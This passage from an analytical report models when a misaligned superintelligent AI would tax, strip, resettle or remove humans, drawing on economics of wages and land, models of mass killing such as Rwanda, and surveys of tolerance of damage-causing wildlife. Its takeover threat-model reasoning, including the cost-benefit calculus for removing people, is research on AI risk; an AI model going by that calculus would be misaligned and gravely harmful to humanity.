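| δ | Taxing | Stripping | Removal if c = 20 | Removal if c = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 150 | 140 | 180 | 260 |
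| 0.95 | 600 | 290 | 480 | 860 |
| 0.99 | 3,000 | 1,090 | 2,080 | 4,060 |

Thompson's condition holds in every row, because taxing always beats stripping. When the space is worth 20 a year, a more patient AI has more reason to keep people, and at δ = 0.95 it would rather tax them even if removing them were free. When the space is worth 40, a more patient AI has more reason to remove them. For people to be safe, removing them must cost more than 110 at δ = 0.80 and more than 1,060 at δ = 0.99. A very patient AI's choice depends almost entirely on whether T is greater than c.

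The encompassing interest therefore protects humans only while their output is worth more to the AI than the land they occupy. Olson's warlords could assume this was true of their farmers, since the land earned little without them. An AI with robots could not assume it, because the robots might work the land instead. The value of human work to the AI might also be falling just as empty land ran out.

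### Comparative advantage and the horses

Thompson expects human work to stay useful because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose an AI can produce 100 engineering designs or 100 kg of zinc in an hour, while a human can produce one design or 10 kg of zinc. The AI gives up one design for each kilogram of zinc it produces, while the human gives up only a tenth of a design. If they trade at half a design per kilogram, the human can mine for an hour and exchange the zinc for five designs instead of producing one. The AI gets 10 kg of zinc for five designs instead of giving up ten to produce the zinc itself.

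Comparative advantage doesn't determine how much the human gains. The AI could mine those 10 kg itself in six minutes, so it won't pay more for the human's hour than six minutes of its own time is worth. If an hour of AI time costs ten cents, the human can earn at most one cent an hour, which is too little to buy food. The principle also assumes that the alternative to trade is being left alone, but a much stronger agent may be able to steal. In Thompson's model, the AI gains more from theft than from trade whenever humans have a surplus to steal.

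Human wages therefore depend on how scarce AI time is. Thompson assumes the AI has more valuable work to do than mining zinc, such as designing nanomachines. But it wouldn't have to interrupt that work if it could start another copy of itself. A reader of *What about the horses* estimated that producing a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000, while a new AI worker takes about 20 minutes. Once copies can be made that quickly, the scarce resources are the hardware, energy and land they run on, and humans need energy and land too.

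Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, works through what this would do to wages. His model, with some letters changed to avoid a clash, is

Y = A·Lᵖ·Mᵠ·Nʳ, where p + q + r = 1.

Output Y depends on technology A, labour L (human and AI together), machines M and land N, which is in fixed supply. The wage is the extra output from one more worker, pY/L, and the rent on a unit of land is rY/N.

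Suppose AI multiplies both labour and machines by a thousand, and r is 0.1. The wage falls by a factor of 1000^0.1, or about two. Doubling A would make up for that, and Barnett thinks technology could keep wages rising for many years. But the wage divided by the rent is pN/(rL), which falls by a factor of a thousand whatever happens to A, so an hour's wage would rent a thousandth as much land. Since people need land to grow food, better technology would help them only if it let them grow much more food per hectare, or grow it without land. In the removal rule, b shrinks relative to c as the number of AIs grows.

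Barnett guesses that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. He adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity. That assumes whoever holds power respects human property and laws, which a misaligned superintelligence might not.

Horses are the standard example of workers who lost out to machines. They presumably kept a comparative advantage over engines in some tasks, but for most horses, that work was no longer worth the cost of feeding and stabling them. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people still keep horses, largely for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car. In the terms used here, intrinsic concern now keeps many horses alive, but it supports far fewer than work once did. Some people are already in a similar position. One reply to *AGI will not make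 labor worthless* notes that about a billion people in Africa can't afford a healthy diet, although comparative advantage applies to them too.

The comparison with horses is limited because humans can retrain, own shares, vote and decide whether to have children. These abilities should help humans a lot in an economy that still runs on human law. They would help much less under an AI that could ignore the law, because only the ability to learn new work would still matter much.

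*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expects people to keep some value by checking AI output and saying what AIs should aim for, though it calls this advantage "strictly provisional". A misaligned AI would have little use for either service, because human checking mostly protects other humans, and an AI that doesn't care what people want has no need to ask them.

Trade might also stop altogether. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) models how money circulates among agents of different abilities. When some are far more powerful than the rest, the weaker agents end up buying nothing from them and so get no economic benefit. Humans could still trade with one another in a separate economy. That would be tolerable if the AI didn't want the land and energy their economy used, but human output would give it no reason not to take them.

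### Paying an AI to do less harm

Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from humans. It would have little reason to rob them, but it might still harm them as a side effect, for example by heating the planet. He responds with the economist Ronald Coase's argument that victims of pollution can pay the polluter to stop if the deal is cheap enough to arrange and enforce. Thompson adds that people will want to pay more when the harm is worse.

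Humans might want to pay an AI to limit its waste heat but have too little to offer. Suppose limiting the heat would cost the AI 100, and everything humans own is worth 60 to it. No deal is possible, even if the heat would kill everyone. An AI that needed nothing would value their property at zero. To make a deal, humans would have to offer something the AI valued at more than the cost of holding back and couldn't simply take, such as work they hadn't done yet.

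They would also need a way to make the AI keep the deal. Paying in instalments would help, because they could stop paying if it broke the deal. But an AI that was paid not to cause harm would have a reason to threaten more harm so that people would pay more.

Finally, somebody has to collect the money. Olson points out that most people in a large population won't contribute voluntarily, because each bears the full cost of their contribution and gets only a tiny share of the benefit. Governments usually solve this by taxing people, and they could do so here unless the AI was already taxing people as heavily as one of Olson's warlords would.

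## Checking whether removal would pay better than sharing

Human rulers have often killed or driven out people they could have taxed. Anderton and Brauer (2019), in *Mass Atrocities and their Prevention*, give what they call a conservative estimate of about 100 million deaths from mass atrocities since 1900. Ideology and fear drove many of these killings, but money can matter too. Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2015), in *Strategic Mass Killings*, model killing as one option open to whoever wins power.

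### How the model works

Two groups share a country, and one of them holds power. Together they produce a surplus of pN + R each period, where N is the total population, p is output per person, and R is resource rents, the income from things like oil or diamonds that takes little labour to produce.

1. Both groups work, and the surplus comes in.
2. The group in power announces how it will divide the surplus. Law or foreign pressure may set a minimum for the other group.
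3. Each group chooses peace or war, and there is peace only if both choose it.
4. If there is war, the fighting destroys d of the surplus. The winner takes power and whatever is left, then decides how many of the losers to kill. Foreign pressure may limit the number.

The survivors start again in the next period, and this repeats indefinitely. Killing people ends their claims on the surplus and any threat they pose, but the winner loses their labour.

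War wastes part of the surplus, so both groups could often do better by sharing it. However, neither can commit to how it will act in the future. A group that holds power today may lose it later, and its rivals could then wipe it out, so it may decide to kill them first. As Anderton and Brauer explain, the model has several equilibria (sets of plans that neither side gains by abandoning), and some are peaceful. But even the one that produces the largest surplus can involve war and mass killing, so better coordination won't always prevent them.

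### The condition for peace

Peace requires

R < (d − pN)(1 − δ) + δpN_s,

where N_s is the size of the stronger group and δ is the discount factor. The same condition can be rearranged as

(1 − δ)(pN + R − d) + δR < δpN_s.

The left side is the prize for winning a war, averaged over time: this period's surplus minus the damage, plus all the rents from then on. The right side is the stronger group's future labour, averaged in the same way. There is peace if that labour is worth more than the prize.

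Suppose there are 100 people, 80 of them in the stronger group, with d = 20 and δ = 0.9. If each person produces 1, the limit on R is −8 + 72 = 64. If each produces only 0.2, the limit falls to 14.4. A country with rents of 30 would therefore be peaceful in the first case but not in the second.

Higher rents endanger people because they add to the prize without making anybody's labour more valuable. Lower productivity reduces the value of future labour much more than it reduces the prize, which shrinks a little because there is less output to seize this period. In the example, cutting p by 0.1 lowers the prize by 1 and the value of labour by 7.2. Either higher rents or lower productivity can cause a war that the weaker group will probably lose.

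Anderton and Brauer connect this logic to Nazi Germany's conquests in Poland and the Soviet Union between 1939 and 1942. They cite the historian Christopher Browning, who found that the conquered areas had little industry and so needed fewer workers. The Nazis came to see the remaining inhabitants as "useless eaters".

The effect of patience also depends on productivity. The table gives the highest rents that are compatible with peace.

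| Output per person | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 64 | 78.4 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 14.4 | 15.8 |
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |

Patient groups are again less likely to target productive people and more likely to target those who produce nothing. Impatient groups care mostly about this period's output, which they can seize, so they gain more by targeting productive people.

In the bottom row, the condition for peace becomes R/(1 − δ) < d. This is the removal rule from the start of the report, with the rents as the keeping cost and the war damage as the removal cost. If labour is worthless and the stronger side doesn't care about the weaker one, only the damage a war would do deters removal.

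### Why a guaranteed share can backfire

Outsiders who want to protect a minority might insist that it get a fair share of the country's income. In the model, this can get the minority killed. Let f be the guaranteed fraction of a proportional share, so that f = 1 gives everyone an equal amount. Peace then requires

f < δpN/(pN + R).

With p = 1 and R = 30, the limit is 90/130, or about 0.69. Sharing is more profitable than killing at a guarantee of 0.6, but less profitable at 0.8.

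If the ruling group is certain to win and the war does no damage, the formula follows from comparing what the group saves by killing the weaker group with what it loses. The total surplus is 130, so a weaker group of 20 people would get 26 if everyone had an equal share. A guarantee of 0.8 of that share entitles them to 20.8 per period. They also produce 20 per period. If the ruling group kills them after this period's work is done, it loses their output only from the next period on, so its average loss is 18 per period. That is less than the 20.8 it saves, so it gains by killing them. If the war destroys 20, the ruling group loses another 2 per period on average. This raises the highest guarantee at which it gains nothing by killing them to 0.77, so 0.8 is still too high.

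Each member of the weaker group produces 1, but an equal share is worth 1.3 because it includes some of the oil rents, so the rulers lose by sharing equally. Without a guarantee, the rulers could offer 0.6 of a proportional share, and both sides would be better off than if the rulers killed the weaker group. The guarantee rules out that deal but doesn't prevent the killing. Landowners respond to a similar incentive when they log a forest early so that no protected species can settle there.

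The result depends on who pays and what else the outsiders enforce. If foreign donors paid the weaker group's share, the rulers would save nothing by killing its members. A foreign power strong enough to enforce a share might also be strong enough to punish killing, which would raise the removal cost. The weaker group is in danger when the rulers must pay its share themselves and killing its members would end that obligation.

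Rwanda may be the closest real case. Between 1990 and 1993, the government faced a rebel army and a domestic opposition that wanted democracy. In a model by Philip Verwimp, which Anderton and Brauer describe, the government would have to share control of the national budget with the opposition. It could avoid this by killing moderate Hutu opponents and driving the others into one of two camps, and it could end the contest by killing the Tutsi. Hundreds of thousands of people died in the genocide of 1994. But the government was also losing ground in the war, so we can't tell from this case how much the prospect of sharing power contributed.

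### What a cap on killing changes

Foreign governments might instead threaten to intervene if the killing passes some limit. If the guarantee stays at 0.8 but the war destroys 25, the rulers keep 109.2 per period in peace. If they fight, win and kill all 20 members of the weaker group, they average 109.5. If they have to stop after killing 10, they average only 108.9, because the survivors still claim their share. An effective cap would therefore preserve the peace.

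But that calculation treats the survivors as harmless, while in the full model they can fight again and might win. A ruling group that can't eliminate its rivals may want to leave as few of them as possible, so a tighter cap can increase the incentive to kill, as Anderton and Brauer note. Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2016), in *Incentives and Constraints for Mass Killings*, conclude that judging either policy requires looking at the country's economy and social divisions. That is no reason to think protection generally fails.

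### Evidence from countries and ethnic groups

Esteban and colleagues tested the model on countries around the world from 1960 to 2007. Their regressions estimated how the risk of mass killing varied with oil income, diamond production and other factors, controlling for civil war and for killings in the previous year. *Development and the Risk of Mass Atrocities* (Hoeffler, 2016) reviews the results. Countries with diamonds or high oil income had a higher risk. So did countries moving to democracy, which fits the result on guaranteed shares, though such transitions often happen amid other upheavals.

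A second test compared ethnic groups, using a dataset on minorities at risk. Groups were more likely to be victims if their home region produced oil or diamonds or had good soil. Good soil makes farmers more productive, which should make them more valuable to keep, but it also makes their land more worth taking. The second effect seems to have been stronger.

A survey in north-western Rwanda found something similar among individuals. Researchers had interviewed residents of one area before the genocide and later traced the survivors. About 5% of the population had been killed, although the first survey had identified only one person as Tutsi. According to Hoeffler, many victims were people whom others had called troublemakers or who owned more land. The killings gave their neighbours a chance to settle scores and seize property.

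There is better causal evidence on how the difficulty of removing a group affects violence against it. Rwanda's dirt roads are often impassable after heavy rain, so Thorsten Rogall used rainfall and distance from the main road to estimate how easily armed groups could reach each village. He found less violence in villages that were harder to reach. Rain is unlikely to have changed how much anybody hated the Tutsi, so this is good evidence that killers respond to how hard it is to reach their victims. A study of 80,000 violent events across Africa between 1997 and 2010 also found more attacks on civilians where logistics were cheaper.

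The findings on resources are less certain. Hoeffler calls them correlates rather than causes, because few cross-country studies account for the possibility that violence affects the economy. For example, mass killing can make a country poorer, which can make poverty look like the cause. Studies also disagree. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol found no significant relationship between genocide and income from natural resources in the period from 1960 to 1999.

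Some countries may also have both oil and violence for an unrelated reason, such as a history of bad government. A study of oil discoveries quoted by the economist Blattman checked for this by comparing each country with itself over time, and the link between oil reserves and the start of civil wars disappeared. It also looked at years in which companies drilled exploratory wells, since finding oil is partly luck. Successful wells led to more military spending but not reliably to more violent challenges to the state. The study was about civil war, so it doesn't rule out an effect of oil on what the winners do afterwards. But war comes before killing in the model, so the study is evidence against one way that rents might lead to killing.

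Very large rents may make a country more peaceful. Basedau and Lay found that violent conflict first rises with oil revenue per person and then falls. They argue that only very rich oil states can afford to buy stability. A ruler with very high revenue per citizen may find it easier to pay people off than to fight them, at least if they are dangerous enough to be worth paying. In the model, by contrast, higher rents always make the condition for peace harder to meet.

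### Dependence, ideology and miscalculation

Resources might also matter apart from their value as a prize. Armies that need food, shelter and information from civilians have a reason to treat them well, something like Olson's encompassing interest. Oil money or foreign sponsorship removes that reason. Hoeffler finds some support for this. Rebels with foreign funding tend to kill more civilians, though one study found no such effect for money from gemstones or drugs.

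Hoeffler points out that rebels commit much of the violence against civilians, but oil companies usually work with governments and stay out of rebel territory, so it is hard to explain rebel killings as an attempt to get the oil. How much the rebels depend on civilians could explain the killings better. Dependence matters for AI as well, because an AI that could run its own power stations and factories would depend on people for very little.

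Ideology is a bigger challenge to the model. Some perpetrators want their victims dead because of their beliefs, even at a loss to themselves. Anderton and Brauer describe a model by Peter Bernholz in which believers give up some of their own consumption to convert others and to get rid of those who won't convert. In the removal rule, v is then negative, and even productive people may not be safe. Barbara Harff's study of genocides since 1955 lists six risk factors, which include an exclusionary ideology but not natural resources. She puts the risk of genocide during civil conflict or regime collapse at about 3% with none of the factors, adds two to six percentage points for each one, and reaches 90% with all six. Other studies find mixed results on ideology, so neither account is clearly better supported.

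Leaders can also promote hatred because it helps them against their opponents, as the economist Edward Glaeser argues. Hoeffler reports that radio broadcasts against the Tutsi increased militia violence in the villages that could receive them. Propaganda can therefore add to killing, whatever the reason for it.

If the killers wanted only income, many of them made a bad bargain. Rwanda's output fell by 58% in 1994 and took 17 years to return to where it would otherwise have been. Across countries that suffered a genocide after the Holocaust, output per worker fell by about 10% and was still down ten years later. In some cases, such as Indonesia after the mid-1960s, the perpetrators' side seems to have prospered. Elsewhere, some perpetrators may have expected to do better than they did, or cared more about holding power than about the size of the economy. Under either explanation, the value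 of the victims' labour protected them less than the model implies.

Foreign punishment may also be weak. Anderton and Anderton (2021), in *The Trade Disruption Hypothesis Fails for State-Sponsored Genocides and Mass Atrocities*, rejected the idea that such killings disrupt trade. Governments that expect to keep trading have one less reason to refrain from them.

### When the weaker group might win

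The calculation for guaranteed shares assumes that the rulers are certain to win, but a small chance of defeat can change the answer. With the guarantee again at 0.8 and war damage at 20, the rulers get 109.2 per period in peace and an average of 110 if they win and kill everyone in the weaker group. If losing would leave them with nothing, a 1% chance of defeat is enough to make peace the better choice.

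This protection weakens as labour loses its value. If people produce nothing and the rents are still 30, the rulers get 25.2 in peace and 28 after a victory. Only a chance of defeat above 10% would then deter them.

Strength can also make a group a target. Anderton and Brauer report that the field's most consistent finding is that mass atrocities are more likely during upheaval and when those in power are threatened. According to Hoeffler, about 93% of mass atrocities between 1900 and 2013 took place during civil wars. The weaker side in these wars was often strong enough to frighten the rulers but too weak to stop them.

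The working paper *Strategic Mass Killings* (Morelli, Rohner and Esteban, 2015), which has the same title as the article, adds that people fight harder when they expect to be massacred if they lose. When one group is much larger, it may be the only one willing to commit a massacre, and the smaller group fights harder from the start to make up for this. When the groups are closer in size, either both are willing or neither is. The threat of a massacre can therefore increase the losses from a war and give frightened people a reason to fight to the end.

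### Humans whose labour an AI does not need

If an AI had no use for human work, p would be close to zero. The AI would want land, minerals and energy, so R would be large. This combination is the most dangerous case in the model. With R = 30 and δ = 0.99, the condition for peace would hold only if humans could do more than 3,000 in damage, which is a hundred periods' worth of rents.

That condition counts all the rents as the prize because either side might win them. An AI that was secure in power would already have most of the rents, so removing humans would gain it only those that humans still used or claimed. Suppose 20% of the population is human, the rest is AI, and neither group's labour adds anything. If R is 30, a guarantee of 0.8 costs the AI 4.8 per period. If removal caused damage of 20, an AI with δ = 0.9 would tolerate a guarantee of up to about 0.33, and a more patient AI with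 δ = 0.99 would tolerate only about 0.03. Humans who claimed less would be safer, but a patient AI would leave them very little if their safety depended on the damage they could do.

A claim to a fixed percentage of the AI's output would also grow with the AI's economy, while the harm humans could do would probably shrink. A fixed amount of land or energy wouldn't grow, but it couldn't go below what people need to live, and that need works like a guarantee that nobody can waive. If each person needs 0.3 per period, an AI with δ = 0.9 gains by keeping them only if each produces more than 0.33, again ignoring any damage they might do.

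A powerful group that cared about the weaker group for its own sake could keep it even when removal would bring in more income. In the example where humans produce nothing and are guaranteed 4.8, an AI that valued their lives at 5.4 per period would keep them even if they could do no damage. The model assumes that groups care only about their own income. That assumption is probably too bleak for most human societies, and nobody knows whether it is too bleak for AI.

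The fear of losing power applies to an AI mainly in the early period, when humans could still threaten it. An AI whose lead humans could no longer threaten would have no reason to strike first out of fear, though it might still want the land.

Finally, a powerful agent can end a claim without killing those who hold it. Morelli and colleagues include forced resettlement in their tests because moving people off the land can also free its resources. An AI might likewise find it easier to move people onto a small reserve than to fight them to the death.

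## What predicts whether people put up with damage from wild animals

In the models of rulers and minorities, the stronger side cares only about income. Surveys of people who live beside wild animals can test this assumption, because these people lose money to the animals and could kill them. In most of these surveys, the amount of money people lose only weakly predicts how tolerant they are.

### The Wildlife Tolerance Model

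Kansky and colleagues built the three-step Wildlife Tolerance Model to explain why people who live with the same animals differ so much in what they will put up with.

1. A person has experience of a species. This covers how often and how closely they have recently met it, plus any strongly emotional encounters in their life, good or bad.
2. The experience shapes the costs and benefits they perceive. Tangible ones involve money, while intangible ones include fear, stress and being glad that the species exists.
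3. The perceived costs and benefits determine tolerance.

Eleven further variables act on the second step. Three concern feelings about animals: interest in them, empathy, and a tendency to see them as humanlike. Five more are a person's general values, their view of whether wildlife exists for human use, their standards for their own behaviour, the expectations of people around them, and their habits. The last three are how well the person thinks they can handle the problem, what they think of the institutions that manage the animals, and the kind of animal.

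The first test of the three steps took place on South Africa's Cape Peninsula, where baboons enter homes to take food. The researchers approached every household on the streets that baboons frequented in five communities, and 403 of the 707 residents who agreed to take part returned the questionnaire. Perceived costs and benefits explained 60% of the variation in tolerance. Experience explained about 30% of the variation in perceived costs and benefits, and the eleven other variables could explain some of the rest.

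The model also gives each link a strength between −1 and 1. The strength was 0.40 for intangible benefits and −0.38 for intangible costs. For monetary costs it was −0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. However, the baboons cost residents only about 0.5% to 1% of their annual income, and Kansky and colleagues thought that money might matter more in poor communities.

### Money losses in poorer places

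Usman, Le Bel and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the determinants of wildlife tolerance in the Kavango-Zambezi Transfrontier Conservation Area*, applied the same model to 262 households in Zimbabwe. The households' cash income averaged $9 per person per month, or about $580 a year for a household of average size. Average yearly damage was $330 from hyenas, $287 from elephants and $155 from baboons. Yet monetary costs had no significant effect on tolerance of any of the three species. Intangible benefits had the largest effect, at 0.80 for hyenas, 0.54 for elephants and 0.48 for baboons.

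Those scores probably overstate the role of benefits, because the survey counted sympathy for the animal, trust in it and enjoyment of living near it as intangible benefits. Someone who enjoys living near hyenas already tolerates them in most senses of the word, so the model may partly be using one measure of tolerance to predict another. The finding about money doesn't have this problem, but the study covered only 107 to 186 households per species and could have missed a small effect.

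A larger study in Tanzania, *Perceived costs as drivers of wildlife management preferences in rural Tanzanian communities* (Kiffner, Raycraft and colleagues, 2026), reached a different conclusion. The researchers asked 680 people in 25 villages what should be done about each of twelve species. Across all species, 42% of answers favoured preventing damage, 38% doing nothing, 11% compensation and 9% reducing the species' population. Support for reduction was highest for hyenas, at 27.5%, and was about 15% for both lions and elephants. Perceived costs predicted these choices better than perceived benefits did.

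The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the Tanzanian study asked what people wanted done. A farmer who loses maize to elephants may want a fence and still be glad there are elephants. People who reported material losses had an estimated 57% chance of choosing prevention and a 16% chance of choosing to reduce the animal population. The estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that people with losses mainly want them to stop, and that many would rather stop them without getting rid of the animals. The study recorded only whether people saw a cost, so it can't show whether bigger losses made them less tolerant.

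### Which animals people put up with

*Meta-Analysis of Attitudes toward Damage-Causing Mammalian Wildlife* (Kansky, Kidd and Knight 2014) pooled 54 publications from 22 countries, with 83,820 responses about 43 species. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means people were more likely to view the animals positively.

| Animals | People reporting damage | Positive attitudes | Odds ratio | Tolerance index |
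|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elephants | 62% | 65% | 2.3 | 0.16 |
| Primates | 49% | 55% | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| Hoofed animals | 55% | 53% | 0.8 | 0.03 |
| Carnivores | 31% | 44% | 0.6 | −0.26 |

Elephants damaged the property of the most people and were still the most popular. Carnivores affected the fewest people and were the least popular.

The tolerance index is the share of people who suffered damage minus the share whose attitudes were not positive, averaged over studies. The index exaggerates the contrast, because a species that harms more people scores higher even if people like it no better. Suppose 53% of people like each of two species, but one has harmed 55% of them and the other 31%. The first scores 0.08 and the second −0.16. That gap of 0.24 is most of the difference between hoofed animals and carnivores in the table.

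The attitudes are better evidence. If people judged animals by how often they did damage, carnivores should have been the most popular group. But the studies recorded only whether damage had occurred, and a lion that kills a family's only cow does more harm than a deer that eats some of the family's beans. The result for elephants is also less certain than the one for carnivores, because it comes from seven publications with 3% of the respondents, and the elephants' index was not significantly higher than that of primates or hoofed animals.

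How much a loss hurts may also explain some differences between people. Small-scale farmers who shared land and commercial farmers were about equally likely to report damage (43% and 39%), but only 26% of the small-scale farmers had positive attitudes, compared with 51% of the commercial farmers. Commercial farmers tend to be richer and can more easily replace an animal.

In the survey reported in *The Nature of the Nuisance* (2015), farmers in two of Canada's Maritime provinces named the species that bothered them. They reported how many dollars each species had cost them over two years, how acceptable that loss was, and whether they would rather have the species on their land. Acceptability runs from −2 to 2, and the preference in the last column runs from −1 (would rather not have it) to 1.

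| Species | Average loss | Acceptability of loss | Wanted on the land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | $10,295 | −0.83 | 0.0 |
| Bears | $4,219 | −1.22 | −0.3 |
| Raccoons | $2,666 | −1.33 | −0.7 |
| Coyotes | $886 | −1.24 | −0.6 |

Deer cost farmers more than eleven times as much as coyotes, but farmers found the losses from deer more acceptable. Across all the species they named, the size of a loss was not significantly related to how acceptable farmers found it. Farmers liked seeing deer and took them as a sign of healthy land. Most saw coyotes as a threat to people, pets or livestock, while they mainly blamed deer for damage to crops and fences. Farmers reported shooting, trapping or poisoning in 54% of cases involving a threatening species, compared with 35.5% of cases involving a species that was only damaging.

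Only 12% of the farmers who received the survey returned it, and between 17 and 28 of them estimated losses for each species in the table, so a modest effect of financial losses on tolerance could easily have gone unnoticed. The reversed order of deer and coyotes would be harder to explain away, unless farmers greatly misjudged what each species cost them.

### Fear and control over the risk

Fear can be a large part of the keeping cost, c, in the removal rule. The Cape Peninsula residents listed 465 problems with baboons, and 68% of them had nothing to do with money. The most serious included worry about children and feeling imprisoned at home. In Tanzania, more than 40% of people said they were afraid of elephants, buffalo, lions, leopards, cheetahs and hyenas, and several of these were the animals whose numbers they most wanted to reduce. Kiffner and colleagues couldn't separate the effect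 of fear from that of other costs, because their statistical model failed when they added fear. Their survey probably undercounted intangible costs, because people rarely mentioned losing sleep to guard their crops, which longer interviews in the region had found to be common.

How dangerous an animal is doesn't by itself predict how people view it. In the meta-analysis, people were much more likely to view tigers positively than coyotes, with odds ratios of 2.4 and 0.3, although tigers are far more dangerous. But tigers and coyotes live near different groups of people, so culture may explain the difference.

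Fear also depends on whether people think they can do anything about the risk. Bruskotter and colleagues describe an experiment in which people became more tolerant of black bears after reading about the benefits of bears and how to avoid trouble with them. In another study, farmers became more tolerant of pumas and jaguars when they received tools to protect their livestock, even where the tools didn't work, presumably because they felt less helpless. A superintelligence that judged risks accurately would be reassured only if it could actually control the danger from humans.

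### Whether the benefit reaches the person who pays

Conservation programmes often try to earn enough from wildlife to cover the costs it imposes. Namibia has gone further than Zambia in giving rural communities income from wildlife, so Kansky, Kidd and Fischer expected Namibians to be more tolerant (*Does money "buy" tolerance toward damage-causing wildlife?*, 2020).

| Species | More tolerant in Namibia? |
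|---|---|
| Lion | yes |
| Elephant | yes |
| Hyena | yes |
| Kudu (a large antelope) | no |
| Baboon | no |

When the researchers controlled for the other variables in the Wildlife Tolerance Model, only non-monetary benefits accounted for the difference, not money. They explain this with crowding theory, which holds that a payment can strengthen or weaken a person's wish to do something for its own sake. In their view, Namibia's programme and the income from it led people to appreciate the animals more, and this appreciation made them tolerant.

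If that is right, the money mattered indirectly, by increasing appreciation. A statistical model that holds appreciation fixed will not show this effect. The two countries also differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that the programme caused the difference. Still, it suggests that being paid to live with an animal may lead people to value it for its own sake, whereas the removal rule treats the benefit b and the intrinsic concern v as separate. Such concern might outlast the payments, though the comparison doesn't test this. *Putting yourself in an animal's shoes* (2024), a later study of Namibian areas where communities manage wildlife, likewise found that empathy and intangible benefits drove tolerance.

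Income from wildlife often goes to someone other than the person whose crops the animals eat. Kiffner and colleagues report that in northern Tanzania, fees from protected areas often pay for schools and clinics, and special wildlife management areas add little to household incomes. Nobody in the Zimbabwean focus groups thought they benefited materially from elephants, hyenas or baboons. A household that bears the damage (c) while others collect the benefit (b) may rationally want the animals gone, even when the country profits from keeping them.

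The Tanzanian data give some support to the idea that sharing the income would help. People who associated a species with tourism had an estimated 6% chance of wanting fewer of the animals, compared with 12% for people who saw no benefit. But villages in community conservation schemes were generally more likely than other villages to favour reducing wildlife populations and to favour compensation. The study didn't match the two groups of villages, so this may be because the scheme villages had more trouble with animals. Compensation for individual losses has a mixed record too. *Paying for Tolerance* reports that Wisconsin livestock producers and bear hunters who had been paid for losses to wolves were no more tolerant than those who had claimed a loss and received nothing.

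### Blame and group loyalty

The same loss can lead to forgiveness or revenge, depending on whom people blame. Some people in Nepal see snow leopard attacks as punishment from a mountain god. In Bangladesh, some villagers regard conflict with elephants as an act of God and say nobody should persecute an elephant, even one that has killed a person. By contrast, villagers in West Kilimanjaro, Tanzania, chased six elephants over a cliff in 2009 after a herd had raided crops and broken water pipes during a drought. People in parts of Africa have long associated hyenas with witchcraft, which may add to the hostility hyenas face for killing livestock.

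Beliefs about blame might also explain an odd result in the meta-analysis. A small group of farmers on shared land, in places where carnivores did damage to nearly everyone, were more positive about carnivores than farmers in places with less damage. More than half of this group lived in Asia, and Kansky and colleagues suggest that Eastern religions may make people more forgiving of wildlife. People may also get used to frequent losses.

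Hostility to wild animals sometimes stems from conflict between people. Bruskotter and colleagues cite research suggesting that some rural communities resent wolves partly because they see wolf protection as imposed by outsiders. People also adopt the views of groups they belong to, so a hunter who has never lost anything to a wolf may still dislike wolves because other hunters do. In Wisconsin, social identity and occupation predicted tolerance of wolves better than personal encounters with them did.

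This helps explain why attitudes to wolves have moved in opposite directions. In general, wolves have gained most support from people who are unlikely to meet one. The share of Americans with positive attitudes rose by more than 40% between 1978 and 2014. Swedes as a whole also became more favourable between 1976 and 2001, while Swedish hunters became less so. Repeated surveys of the same Wisconsin residents in and around wolf territory found that they became more negative, and more willing to poach, between 2001 and 2009. But a recent study in Montana found that both hunters and the general public had become more tolerant.

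### From attitudes to killing

Most of these studies measure what people say about animals, and the answers vary with the question. The Zimbabwean households wanted only slightly fewer elephants, but would accept elephants on their own property on fewer days a year than hyenas or baboons. Usman and colleagues came closer to measuring action by asking when killing an animal would be justified, in seven situations that ranged from seeing it far out in the bush to its having killed someone. They told people to ignore the law and who would do the killing, so the answers measure moral judgement better than intention. The Tanzanian study treated a wish for fewer animals as a sign of intolerance, but such a wish is still only support for an action somebody else might take.

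Two studies of Maasai herders in East Africa looked at the killing of predators. Hazzah, Bath and colleagues (2017), in *From Attitudes to Actions*, interviewed warriors who had killed lions and warriors who had not. General attitudes to lions and involvement in Maasai tradition were among the main predictors of who had killed one. In southern Kenya, *Awareness of environmental legislation as a deterrent for wildlife crime* found that herders with negative attitudes to predators were more likely to use poison. Conflict with wildlife and knowledge of the law were also associated with poison use. Attitudes therefore predict killing, although a warrior may also come to think worse of lions after killing one.

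Attitudes can predict well who kills wild animals, even if most hostile people never do. Imagine 100 herders, of whom 40 dislike lions. Four of those 40 have killed a lion, compared with one of the other 60. The hostile herders are six times as likely to have killed a lion, yet 90% of them haven't. They may fear the law or the lion, or expect their neighbours to disapprove. A survey that assumed every hostile herder had killed a lion would count 40 killers instead of five.

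The share of people who use poison could underestimate the danger to wild animals. The Kenyan study estimated that just under 26% of herders used it. But poison laid for predators can also kill vultures that feed on the carcasses, and an earlier study that tracked vultures by satellite in southern Kenya estimated that poisoning killed up to 33% of them a year.

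## Choosing between payments, legal killing and protection laws for wildlife

A government that wants wild animals to survive among people who resent them can pay those people, let them kill some of the animals, or punish them for killing any. Payments offset the burden of living with the animals. Legal killing makes it easier to remove some animals, in the hope that people will then leave the rest alone. A ban makes killing any of them riskier.

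### Paying for damage

Suppose a wolf costs a farmer 10 a year in lost sheep. Guarding the flock would cost 2 and cut the losses to 4. The table shows the farmer's net gain or loss each year under three policies.

| Policy | Wolf alive, flock unguarded | Wolf alive, flock guarded | Wolf dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | −10 | −6 | 0 |
| Full compensation for damage | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Payment of 10 for a live wolf | 0 | 4 | 0 |

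With no payment, the farmer guards the sheep and would still be better off if the wolf died. Full compensation for lost sheep removes the farmer's reason to kill the wolf but gives no reason to keep it alive. It also removes the financial reason to guard the sheep, so the public pays for losses of 10 instead of 4. Economists use the term moral hazard for this tendency to take less care when someone else covers the losses. Paying the farmer for a live wolf avoids the problem because the farmer keeps whatever guarding saves.

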